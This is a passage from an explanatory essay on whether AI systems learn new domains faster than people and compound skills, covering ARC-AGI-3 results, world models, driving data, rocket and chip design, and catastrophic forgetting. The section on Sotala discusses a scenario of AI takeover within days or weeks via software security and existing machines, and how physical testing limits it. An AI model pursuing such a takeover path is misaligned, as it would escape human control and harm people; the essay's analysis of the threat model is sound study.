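a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number taken by a middling player among the people who finished the level. ARC Prize caps h/a at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the total. Taking twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and taking ten times as many would score 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action.

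Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that completes only the first three, with twice the human number of actions, scores 25% on each of them and 25% × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%, for the game. A total of 10% doesn't mean the system solved a tenth of the games.

The claim that people can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed every level, which was ARC Prize's condition for keeping a game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that nine of ten players completed one game, while only two completed another and three completed only its first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

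| Model | When | Games | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Private | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Private | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Private | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

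The March figure uses a revised scoring method. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at launch, when ARC Prize still compared systems with the second-best of the ten human players. The increase over the following six months was very large under either method.

Astra's two results come from different harnesses, the programs that pass information between a model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories to fit in its input. Without its earlier reasoning, a model may have to work out again what it understood a few moves before.

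In July, OpenAI had already found that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, considered general settings fair if they were available to every customer and not made for the test, but he objected to harnesses that contain knowledge about the games. Earlier trials support this distinction. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on one game, but the model still scored zero on another.

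The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. The Provider Adapter result is better for comparing Astra with people, because people also remember their recent thoughts.

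On that comparison, Astra learned these games at least as efficiently as people, measured by actions. According to R&D World, a run with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The agent that Dubey and colleagues tested in 2018 needed hundreds of times as many actions as a person.

Astra's results don't show that it learns as efficiently as people in general. It needed a vast amount of training data to become good at learning new games, and it doesn't retain what it learns about a game in context. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while people can finish each game in about 20 minutes.

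Some of the progress may also come from training on similar games, even though Astra's private test games were new to it. ARC Prize had found signs of such training with its earlier puzzles, when Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colors without being told it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

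The newest models may also be improving at games because of skills they learned in other subjects. ARC Prize observed Astra writing the rules of a game as logical statements and inventing a shorthand to track the board. This looks like transfer from mathematics and programming, which would support premise 3. A proper test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without those subjects.

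### Learning the simulator itself

AlphaZero's developers could give it the rules of chess. When nobody can write the rules down, a system may be able to learn an approximate simulator from recorded experience and then practice inside it. This kind of simulator is usually called a world model.

EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, learned to play old Atari video games from about two hours of real play on each. Its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline. It planned ahead with its world model and reused old experience to learn more. It still did badly on some games that reward the player only after a long series of correct actions.

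Dreamer 4 (2025) learned the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings. It built a world model from the video and practiced only inside that model. It then found diamonds in the real game, which takes thousands of correct steps. The world model learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements.

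Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has argued that comparisons of machines with humans should count imagined practice. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the other 40 million inside its own model of chess, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important, because a person doesn't play anything like that many games in their head. But a developer with plenty of computing power and little data does gain from replacing real practice with imagined practice, and gains most in activities where real practice is slow or dangerous.

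### Twenty hours at the wheel

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimated that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles autonomously on public roads, about 330,000 times the teenager's distance. Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system, about 17 million times the teenager's distance.

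Patel added that even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience, the companies had needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A rough calculation supports this for Tesla but not for Waymo. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles took about 333 million hours, or 3,600 times as long. Waymo's 200 million miles took about 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as long.

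Neither total directly measures training data. Both overstate the real driving used, because companies train on selected recordings and many of the miles came after the cars could already drive. But they also leave out a great deal of simulated driving. Waymo trains its system on billions of simulated miles, using a world model that generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would detect. Tesla trains in a world model built from its customers' video.

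These simulators have not made driving as quick to learn as chess. The rules of chess describe every possible game exactly, but a driving simulator has to predict what a cyclist or a distracted driver will do. Developers build the simulator largely from recordings of real driving, so it is probably least reliable in the rare situations where practice matters most.

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, so development has taken about 17 years, roughly as long as a person takes to reach driving age. A company can install an improved driving model in every suitable car, whereas each person has to learn to drive from the beginning. Premise 4 therefore holds for driving even though the learning was slow.

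### Could a machine learn like the teenager?

In June 2026, Byrnes and a defender of current methods argued over what it shows that a teenager can learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours. The defender objected that this count leaves out nearly two decades of something like pretraining. By the time teenagers start driving, they can already judge distances, predict where people are going and read signs. The experiment by Dubey and colleagues supports this objection by showing how much people slow down when their earlier knowledge stops being useful.

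Byrnes agreed that comparing 30 hours of practice with a fleet's data is unfair, but said that no existing learning algorithm could match the teenager even with a similar upbringing. A developer cannot train a general algorithm on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, let it practice in a real car for 30 hours, and get a driver as good as a person. If that were possible, he argued, somebody would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

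The defender accepted that some ideas were still missing, particularly about how to learn a world model that transfers to new situations. But they gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, which is less than a fifth of a 16-year-old's waking life but nearly 600 times the teenager's 30 hours of practice. So even if the guess is right, the system would not have learned to drive as the teenager does, quickly and after learning mostly other things.

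The two also disagreed about the car's computer. The defender thought the right algorithm might produce a model too big to run in a car, which would explain why companies had not taken this easier route. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has more than 3,000 times as many connections. The Chinchilla formula gives the argument some support, since a smaller model needs more data to reach the same performance.

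Model size is not a full answer to Byrnes, though. A company could run a large model in a data center and test whether it learned to drive a simulated car after 30 hours of practice. A model that passed would be valuable even if it could not yet run in a car, because the company could use it to train a smaller one.

Three months after this exchange came Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which weaken the broader suggestion that machines cannot use what they have already learned to pick up something new with little practice. The results are weaker evidence about driving, because in those games nothing happens until the player acts, the same action always has the same effect, and nobody gets hurt when the player experiments.

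## Engineering: learning when designs must be tested

Engineering is a hard test of premise 2, that machines learn each domain far faster than people, because practice with real objects is slow and expensive. When a self-driving car brakes too late, the mistake is evident within seconds, but an engineer who chooses the wrong foundation for a bridge may not find out for years.

### How a person becomes an engineer

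In the United States, it usually takes about eight years to get a license to approve designs for public works. Candidates earn a four-year degree, pass an exam on the fundamentals, work for about four years under experienced engineers and then pass a second exam. Many engineers in manufacturing never need a license, and other countries have different rules.

Students learn mechanics and the properties of materials from books. They also spend a lot of time on calculations, such as how thick a beam must be to carry a given load. Much of this is available to a language model as text, and a program can check many of the calculations.

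Engineers also learn from things that break. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of the wind, but not for the way a light, flexible deck can start to twist and draw more energy from the wind with each twist. Someone who had read the design manuals of the 1930s a thousand times faster would probably have made the same mistake. Engineers now routinely test models of long bridges in wind tunnels.

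### Designing rockets in a simulator

In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) trained a language model to design high-powered rockets like those university teams enter in competitions. The model chose a motor and materials from lists of commercial options, and set the dimensions of the body, nose, fins and parachutes. A program called RocketPy then simulated the flight, while other code estimated the cost and checked whether the rocket would break.

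In the first task, the rocket had to get as close as possible to an altitude of 3,048 meters (10,000 feet). The score was:

Score = 0.5 × altitude + 0.1 × structure + 0.1 × drift + 0.15 × cost + 0.15 × landing

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The altitude part is 1 minus the fraction by which the rocket misses the target altitude, and the structure part is 1 if the rocket stays intact. The parts for landing distance, cost and impact speed fall steadily, reaching 0 at 914 meters from the launch site, $1,000 and 25 meters a second.

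For example, a rocket might reach 90% of the target height, stay intact, drift 457 meters, cost $700 and land at 10 meters a second. It would score 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.09 = 0.735, or 73.5 out of 100.

In the second task, the rocket had to land near a point about 5.65 kilometers away. Landing accuracy counted for 75% of the score, structure for 15%, and cost and landing speed for 5% each.

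Simonds trained Qwen 2.5, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, separately on each task by reinforcement learning. The model produced designs in batches of 64, and the simulator scored them. For comparison, a person with several years' experience of university rocketry competitions had ten attempts at each task, with the results of each flight as feedback. General models without special training also got feedback between attempts.

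| Designer | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, average before training | 19 | 2 |
| Qwen, average after training | 76 | 94 |
| Qwen, best design | 80.0 | 95.6 |
| Human, first attempt | 44.3 | 46 |
| Human, best attempt | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Best general model with feedback | 75.7 (Claude 3.7) | 71.8 (o1) |

After 50 training steps on the altitude task, Qwen's average design was about as good as the person's best, and after 84 steps on the landing task it was better. Simonds estimated that the model needed about 3,000 simulated flights to overtake the person, who had come close to their own best by the fifth attempt. As in games, the model needed hundreds of times as much practice as the person, but this mattered little because the flights were simulated.

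Earlier learning helped the general models at the start. On the altitude task, Claude 3.7's designs averaged 62 without feedback, well above the person's first attempt. But after 30 attempts, it had not reached the person's best score. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may have overcome this limit.

Simonds argued that Qwen's existing knowledge was also why 3,000 flights were enough, and that a system starting from random designs would need orders of magnitude more. That is plausible, but he did not train such a system. He also did not compare Qwen with a conventional optimization program, which could have tried 3,000 designs too.

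The comparison with the person is weak in other ways. It compares the model's best design out of thousands with the best of ten by a single person. Simonds also scored Qwen on the tasks it had trained on and did not report how it did with a different target or wind. The result is evidence that the model solved two design problems, which is much less than learning rocketry. Its 3.4-point lead on the altitude task is also small, since a rocket that flew identically but cost $227 less would gain as many points.

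The simulator leaves out most of what happens in a workshop, such as weak glue joints and slightly crooked fins. Simonds found that small changes to a design sometimes had large effects on the flight, so these imperfections could matter a good deal. Qwen's best simulated landing was within 12 meters of the target. RocketPy's predictions of peak altitude have been within 2% of real flights, but 2% of 3,048 meters is about 61 meters. A real rocket built to Qwen's design might therefore land much farther away.

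### Chip layout and the dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip is a stronger test in one respect, because Google has used its layouts in real chips made by outside factories. AlphaChip arranges a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as memory, among the much smaller cells that perform the logic. Poor placement makes wires longer, which can slow the chip and waste power.

AlphaChip places the macros one at a time on a grid, and another program arranges clusters of the smaller cells around them. The reward for reinforcement learning depends on an estimate of the layout's quality:

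Proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Lower values of the formula are better. The formula is a proxy because engineers can't get good estimates of speed and power use until other software has placed every cell and routed every wire, which takes much longer.

In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce chip layouts that equaled or beat human ones on every key measure. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) reported in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Google had used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips.

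They also reported that practice on earlier chip blocks made AlphaChip faster on new ones. On one open-source processor, a version without this pretraining took 48 hours to approach what the pretrained version produced in 6. Pretraining for the main results in *Nature* took 48 hours, so on the same hardware, saving 42 hours per block would make up for that time by the second block. This would be a clear case of compounding within one narrow skill.

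Cheng, Kahng and colleagues disputed the claims in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They compared Google's method with simulated annealing, among others. Simulated annealing is a much older method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve it and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. *Communications of the ACM* reported their initial finding that human experts and simulated annealing usually did better than Google's method.

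Goldie and colleagues replied that the test was unfair because the critics had left out pretraining, used 26 programs to collect experience where Google used 512, stopped training too early and chosen chips made with older technology. They compared the test to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go.

In a late-2025 revision, Cheng and colleagues tried to answer these objections. They used the pretrained model Google had released, 256 collection programs, more modern chip designs and twice the suggested amount of training. Simulated annealing still had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine tests. On the larger chips, human experts' layouts beat those of the pretrained AlphaChip in five of six tests of final quality. In one test, AlphaChip took 64 hours, compared with 11 for annealing, and used about 24 times as much computation. AlphaChip did beat annealing on one measure of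 signal delays in six of the nine tests.

Pretraining had mixed results. On three versions of the open-source processor, Cheng and colleagues found that pretrained models took about as long to reach a good layout as a model trained from scratch. On a design four times as large, however, only the pretrained models succeeded.

They also found that the reward gave the system quick feedback on something only loosely related to what the engineers wanted. For 30 good layouts of one chip, they compared the ranking by proxy cost with the rankings by final measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings agreed completely, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, but below 0.1 for both measures of timing.

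Google's use of AlphaChip is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough for commercial products, but it does not show whether another method would have done better, because Google's chip designs are private. Goldie and colleagues cited a blind internal comparison from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat two leading commercial programs, but said the software licenses prevented them from publishing such comparisons. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Goldie and Mirhoseini helped create AlphaChip and Kahng helped create a competing program. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* results as of November 2025.

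The time saved is also uncertain. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Goldie and Mirhoseini's new company, says in *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* that AlphaChip cut this stage of design from months to hours. But the human experts in Cheng and colleagues' study took less than 12 hours per design. Google's chips may be harder to design, and the months may include many rounds of revision, but the claim needs a more careful comparison than the page provides.

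### What makes expertise possible

The rocket and chip cases both depended on quick feedback from a computer. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) used research on human experts to ask when this kind of learning is possible.

He began with a list that the psychologist James Shanteau published in 1992. Shanteau included weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots among the professions whose experts perform well, and court judges, stock brokers and intelligence analysts among those whose experts perform badly. Engineers were in neither group.

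Sotala attributed the difference partly to feedback. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right. An intelligence analyst faces a new kind of case each time and may never find out.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had reached a similar view in 2009. They concluded that people can develop reliable intuition if three conditions hold:

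- The field has stable regularities, so that the same signs tend to precede the same outcomes.
- The learner gets prolonged practice.
- Feedback is quick and clear.

The first condition can be met even when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein gave poker and warfare as examples of fields where good decisions reliably improve the odds, though a skilled person can still lose.

Sotala thought AI systems would face similar requirements because they also learn by finding regularities. A rough application to engineering looks like this:

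| Work | Regularities | Practice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with good tests | Very stable | Millions of attempts | Often seconds, and usually clear |
| Design in a simulator | As reliable as the simulator | Thousands of attempts or more | Seconds to hours, but may be wrong about the real object |
| Built parts | Stable, with some variation in materials and manufacture | Limited by the cost of prototypes | Often weeks or months, and fairly clear |
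| Large projects, such as dams | Stable physics, but each site is different | A few in a career | Years, and hard to trace to one decision |

Software has the advantage of automatic tests. A dam obeys physical laws as reliably as a small bracket does, but an engineer can break hundreds of brackets to test them and can't do that with dams. Combining the records of many projects would give an AI more experience than any one engineer has. But those records may leave out the decisions that mattered, and nobody can rerun a project with one decision changed.

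Better tools can change which fields are learnable. Sotala's example was weather forecasting, which relied largely on guesswork until modern meteorology gave forecasters objective signs to work from. Sensors inside a bridge might similarly help engineers learn by revealing damage years before the bridge fails.

### How long a test takes

Concrete shows how a physical process can set a minimum time for testing. It keeps gaining strength for weeks after builders pour it, and engineers commonly judge its strength by crushing samples after 28 days. An AI that invented a new mixture in a second would still have to wait 28 days for that result, though it could test a thousand mixtures at once and learn far more from the same 28 days.

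Engineers already save some time by testing concrete samples after seven days and estimating their later strength. This works for familiar mixtures because engineers have records of how similar ones behaved. For a new kind of cement, they have to collect those records first.

A project usually needs several rounds of testing, because a failure leads to a new design that also needs a test. Suppose a team has 24 prototypes, each of which takes eight weeks to build and test. Working on one at a time would take 192 weeks, and working on six at a time would take 32. Working on all 24 at once would take eight weeks, but the team couldn't use what it learned from one prototype's failure to improve another.

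Now suppose the team needs at least three rounds, with four weeks of design work before each. The project takes 36 weeks. Even an AI that did the design work instantly would only cut this to 24 weeks, a saving of a third. If a better simulation caught enough mistakes to remove one round, the time would fall further, to 16 weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show why a good simulator may be worth more than a faster designer.

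Chip design has the same structure. AlphaChip could produce a layout in hours, but according to Goldie and colleagues, Google sent the three generations of chips with AlphaChip layouts to manufacturing 13 months apart, in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. Google may have had commercial reasons for that schedule, so 13 months shouldn't be taken as a physical minimum. But layout is only one step in designing a chip, and Sequoia Capital says the whole process typically takes several years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

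*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that AI could speed up a much earlier stage, in which architects decide how a processor should work. It predicts that automated exploration could evaluate thousands of candidate designs in weeks, where a human team needs months or years. Architects would then have less need to guess which programs people will be running years later. This is a prediction rather than a measured result, and it covers only exploration, so the factory would still need time to make the chip.

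Safety approval also adds time. Certifying a new airliner usually takes years, partly because the manufacturer has to test real aircraft and partly because regulators have to examine the evidence. AI could speed up the paperwork, and a government in a hurry could waive some of it. An organization that ignored the rules could skip approval, but it would still need to find out whether the aircraft could fly safely.

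Earning people's trust can also take longer than getting a good test score. Goldie and colleagues recalled that they had to work for a long time before Google's chip team would use AlphaChip's layouts, even after those layouts were beating human ones on the team's measures. The chip team had good reason to be cautious, since a mistake could have damaged a project worth billions of dollars.

### Sotala's conclusion about days or weeks

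The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in 2016 that an AI would have to learn slowly because knowledge requires interaction with the world. Sotala replied that a learner can also get feedback from recorded material. A chess student can guess a grandmaster's next move in a recorded game and then check it, without playing anybody. An AI could similarly test its predictions of human behavior against online videos, forums and emails.

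He accepted that physics would probably require new experiments. But he thought an AI could concentrate on fields where it could learn without them, such as mathematics and software security, and might gain enough capability from those fields alone. He concluded that an AI takeover within "mere days or weeks" remained plausible.

Sotala did not rule out an AI becoming superhuman in a very short time, because he had not found a way to set a practical minimum on the time it would need. He did not estimate how likely this was. In a later manuscript, he dropped the sentence about days or weeks from the abstract, but still wrote in the introduction that AI might develop significant real-world capabilities in a relatively short time.

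Sotala's scenario avoids the fields that need physical tests, so the time those tests take does not refute it. That time does limit what such an AI could do in its first weeks. It could use existing machines and look for faults in existing software, but it would have to wait for new factories, aircraft or chips like everyone else. Sotala also left open how other AI systems of the time might detect it and respond.

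## One system learning many skills in turn

The general learner in Premise 1 could be one system or one method that developers apply many times. AlphaZero was general only as a method, because it used a separate network for each game. For skills to compound, the learner has to keep each skill while it learns the next, and neural networks do not do this by default.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose a network learns to recognize handwritten digits and then trains only on pictures of clothing. The new training changes the network's weights (its adjustable settings) to reduce its mistakes on clothing. Many of those weights also help it recognize digits, but the new data contain no digits, so training does not correct any loss of that skill. After enough training on clothing, the network can no longer tell a 3 from an 8. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting,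 since at least 1989.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tested a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. A large network usually has many combinations of weights that do a task equally well, so one that suits the new task probably lies close to the one it already has. To find it, their method in effect attaches a spring to each weight, and the spring is stiffer if the weight matters more to the old task:

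Loss = L_B + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

L_B is the error on the new task, B. θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ_A,i is its value after the network learned the old task, A. F_i is the weight's importance to A, roughly how sharply the error on A rises when that weight changes. λ sets how much remembering A matters relative to learning B.

An invented network with two weights shows why the springs need different stiffness. Both weights equal 1 after task A. Moving the first does a lot of harm to A (F = 10), while moving the second does very little (F = 0.1). Task B only requires the two weights to add up to 4, and its error is the square of the shortfall. With λ set to 1, the results are:

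| Training on B | Weights afterwards | Added error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No springs | 2.00 and 2.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal springs, both with F = 10 | 1.29 and 1.29 | 0.41 | 2.04 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.02 and 2.89 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Without springs, the network learns B but ruins its performance on A. Equally stiff springs protect A but leave about half of B's original error of 4. The last method makes nearly all of the change in the weight that matters little to A.

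Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern with real digits when they scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Elastic weight consolidation let a network learn a series of these tasks with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed the benefit, though the method slightly hindered learning new tasks.

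Atari video games were harder. Each experiment used ten games chosen at random from 19 that a similar agent could play at human level after training on that game alone. A single network practiced one game for a long stretch, then moved to another, sometimes returning to earlier ones. The researchers periodically tested it on all ten. Human-level play or better earned one point per game, so the highest possible total was 10.

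With ordinary training, the agent's total score stayed below 1 because it never learned to play more than one game at a time. Elastic weight consolidation let it learn several, though it scored less than ten separate networks would have.

The agent also had help from a separate store of recent experience for each game, a few weights used only for that game, and a program that recognized which game it was playing. The measure of importance underestimated how much some weights mattered. When the researchers randomly changed weights that it rated as irrelevant, the agent's score fell.

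### Mixing the lessons

Kirkpatrick and colleagues described training on all the tasks together as a simpler way to prevent forgetting. If digits and clothing arrive in random order, the network has to find weights that suit both. They considered this impractical for an agent that meets its tasks one at a time, because it would have to store examples of every old task and keep practicing on them.

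The developer of a language model usually has those examples already. Pretraining text mixes English, French, chemistry and Python, so the model learns them at the same time. Later training stages come in sequence, but developers can mix old material into them too. When Moonshot AI added images to a model it had trained on text, it continued pretraining on text and images together.

"One after another" only partly describes how AI systems learn. A leading model learns English and Python over the same period, so there is often no completed first skill whose effect on the second can be measured. Most of the evidence about compounding comes from experiments that deliberately separate the subjects a model learns.

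Repeating old material also takes training, which works against compounding. Suppose a system learns ten skills in sequence, and each would take one unit of training alone. If every new stage repeats the training for every earlier skill, the total is 55 units instead of 10. If it repeats only a tenth of that training, the total is 14.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the total depends on the amount of old material the system must repeat to keep its earlier skills.

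### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Even after mixed pretraining, a later training stage can damage what the model learned before. The amount of damage depends on the kind of training.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated older skills. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning made them substantially worse. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss in older skills.

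The explanation they offered is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behavior less. They measured the change on the new task by its KL divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y) / p₁(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gave to answer y, and p₁(y) is the probability after training.

In one of their tests, a small network had to tell whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose that, when shown an even digit, the network starts with a 60% probability of answering "4", 20% of answering "2" and 20% of giving an odd answer. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it might end at 74.25%, 24.75% and 1%, a KL of about 0.43. Training it only on the answer "2" might instead push it to 1%, 98% and 1%, a KL of about 2.74. Both networks give an even answer 99% of the time, but the second has changed much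 more.

KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network, whichever training method the researchers used, and for 71% in the language models. The researchers also calculated which set of correct answers was closest to the small network's original behavior. When they fine-tuned the network on those answers, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers matters more than the method.

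However, each of these models learned only one new task. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) cites later work in which reinforcement learning led to severe forgetting over a sequence of tasks. Reinforcement learning also does little for a model that almost never succeeds at a task, because there are few successes to reinforce. Developers then need to train the model on examples from outside, which tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning does.

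### What carries over from mathematics and code

Training on one subject may also improve a model's performance in others. Huan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other fields better than supervised fine-tuning did. The same year, researchers assembled Guru, a collection of about 92,000 problems with checkable answers, and used it to compare six kinds of reasoning. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on other fields, but they needed direct practice with logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables to improve much at those.

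The Guru researchers noted that models see much more mathematics, code and science in pretraining than they see of the other three fields. Practice in one field may therefore help a model use what it has already read about another. That is useful, but it is a narrower effect than the one described in premise 3. If learning compounded, a model would gain most in the fields it had seen least, since it would have the most left to learn there. As with the transfer from English to Python, the benefit depends on how much the fields have in common.

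### Learning after release

Mixing works when developers know in advance what they want to teach, but a model in use will encounter new facts and tasks that were not in its training data.

A model can learn some skills in context, but only temporarily. Many systems therefore write notes and read them later, which makes in-context learning last longer without changing the model's weights. Continual learning, in the sense used here, does change the weights, so the model can use what it learned without rereading anything.

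In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model, SEAL, write its own training material. SEAL reads a passage, writes notes on some of its implications and fine-tunes itself on those notes. The researchers then asked it questions about the passage without showing the passage again. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers.

The 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training, and only 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Fine-tuning with implications the model wrote before reinforcement learning raised its score to 39.7%. With implications it wrote after reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0%, slightly better than with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1.

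SEAL also learned to choose its own training settings for simple visual puzzles. It solved them in 72.5% of attempts, while a model of the same design that had only examples in its prompt solved none. But the test used eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with suitable training.

Zweiger and colleagues found that SEAL's performance on earlier passages declined as it learned later ones. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this decline and tested a longer sequence of passages. Their model, SCoL, chooses which of its 28 layers to change for each passage, and its reward falls if it forgets earlier passages. After 100 passages, the model correctly answered 1.30% of questions about the earlier ones with SEAL's procedure and 20.46% with SCoL.

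That is a large improvement on SEAL, but by the end of the sequence SCoL still scored lower than the unmodified model, which got 28.17% without reading any of the passages. Choosing which layers to change for each passage did little to help SCoL remember, since always changing the last ten layers gave 20.10%.

The results were better on long documents. SCoL read each document in pieces, changed its weights after each piece, and then answered a question without seeing the document again. On documents of up to 32,000 tokens, it got 42.3% right, compared with 38.0% for the original model when given the whole text. On documents twice as long, the figures were 37.0% and 35.5%. The tests used only 40 shorter and 20 longer documents, so the small difference on the longer ones means little.

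### Remembering and changing one's mind

A good continual learner also has to discard things at the right time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one 8-billion-parameter language model. In one test, the model trained on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. A method that rewrites the model's instructions produced a large gain in finance, but almost all of it disappeared during the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version, was the only method that left all three scores at or above where they started.

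The same caution was a disadvantage when facts changed. The researchers gave the model monthly updates from Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and also tested it on facts that had not changed. With self-distillation, its score on these unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning handled the updates better but did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where a good prediction can still turn out wrong.

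No method in the comparison did well at everything, and a method that suited one kind of learning could fail at another. The model was small and did not use extended reasoning, so larger systems might do better.

### Notes compared with weights

Lenton and colleagues tested notes and lasting changes on the same stream of puzzles. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one colored grid into another. Over 200 rounds, 25 kinds of puzzle recurred with new grids each time, so the model could reuse a remembered rule but not an old answer. The penalty was one point for each example the model requested and each wrong answer, or 16 points if it failed altogether.

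Afterwards the researchers stopped all learning and tested the model on fresh puzzles of the familiar kinds and on 100 puzzles with new rules. They calculated:

Share saved = (cost without memory − cost with memory) / cost without memory

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model. A share of 0.29 means the model needed 29% less of this paid feedback.

| What the model kept | Share saved, familiar rules | Share saved, new rules |
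|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| A larger model's notes and programs, with expert instructions for both models | 0.34 | None measurable |
| A library of programs checked against the examples | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Changes to its weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Stronger models benefited more from notes. The larger GLM-5.3 Flash saved 0.74 on familiar rules when the researchers told it exactly what to store. Without those instructions it saved only 0.25, partly because the software often failed to show it the right note. But no system that relied on notes got measurably better at new rules, even though the puzzles share many building blocks.

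The small model's weights changed as it learned to imitate GLM, which had expert instructions that the small model did not see, so it was not learning independently. The researchers' attempts to train it without a teacher failed. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the surrounding software. Before training, the model solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with that software and 31 without it. Afterwards it solved 47 to 52, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

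These are the easiest of three sets of puzzles, and Lenton works for a company that builds agent systems. Even so, the comparison suggests that an AI with good notes could build up a lot of knowledge about one job without getting better at learning the next. Premise 3 depends on the AI getting better at learning.

### Installing a skill or learning it

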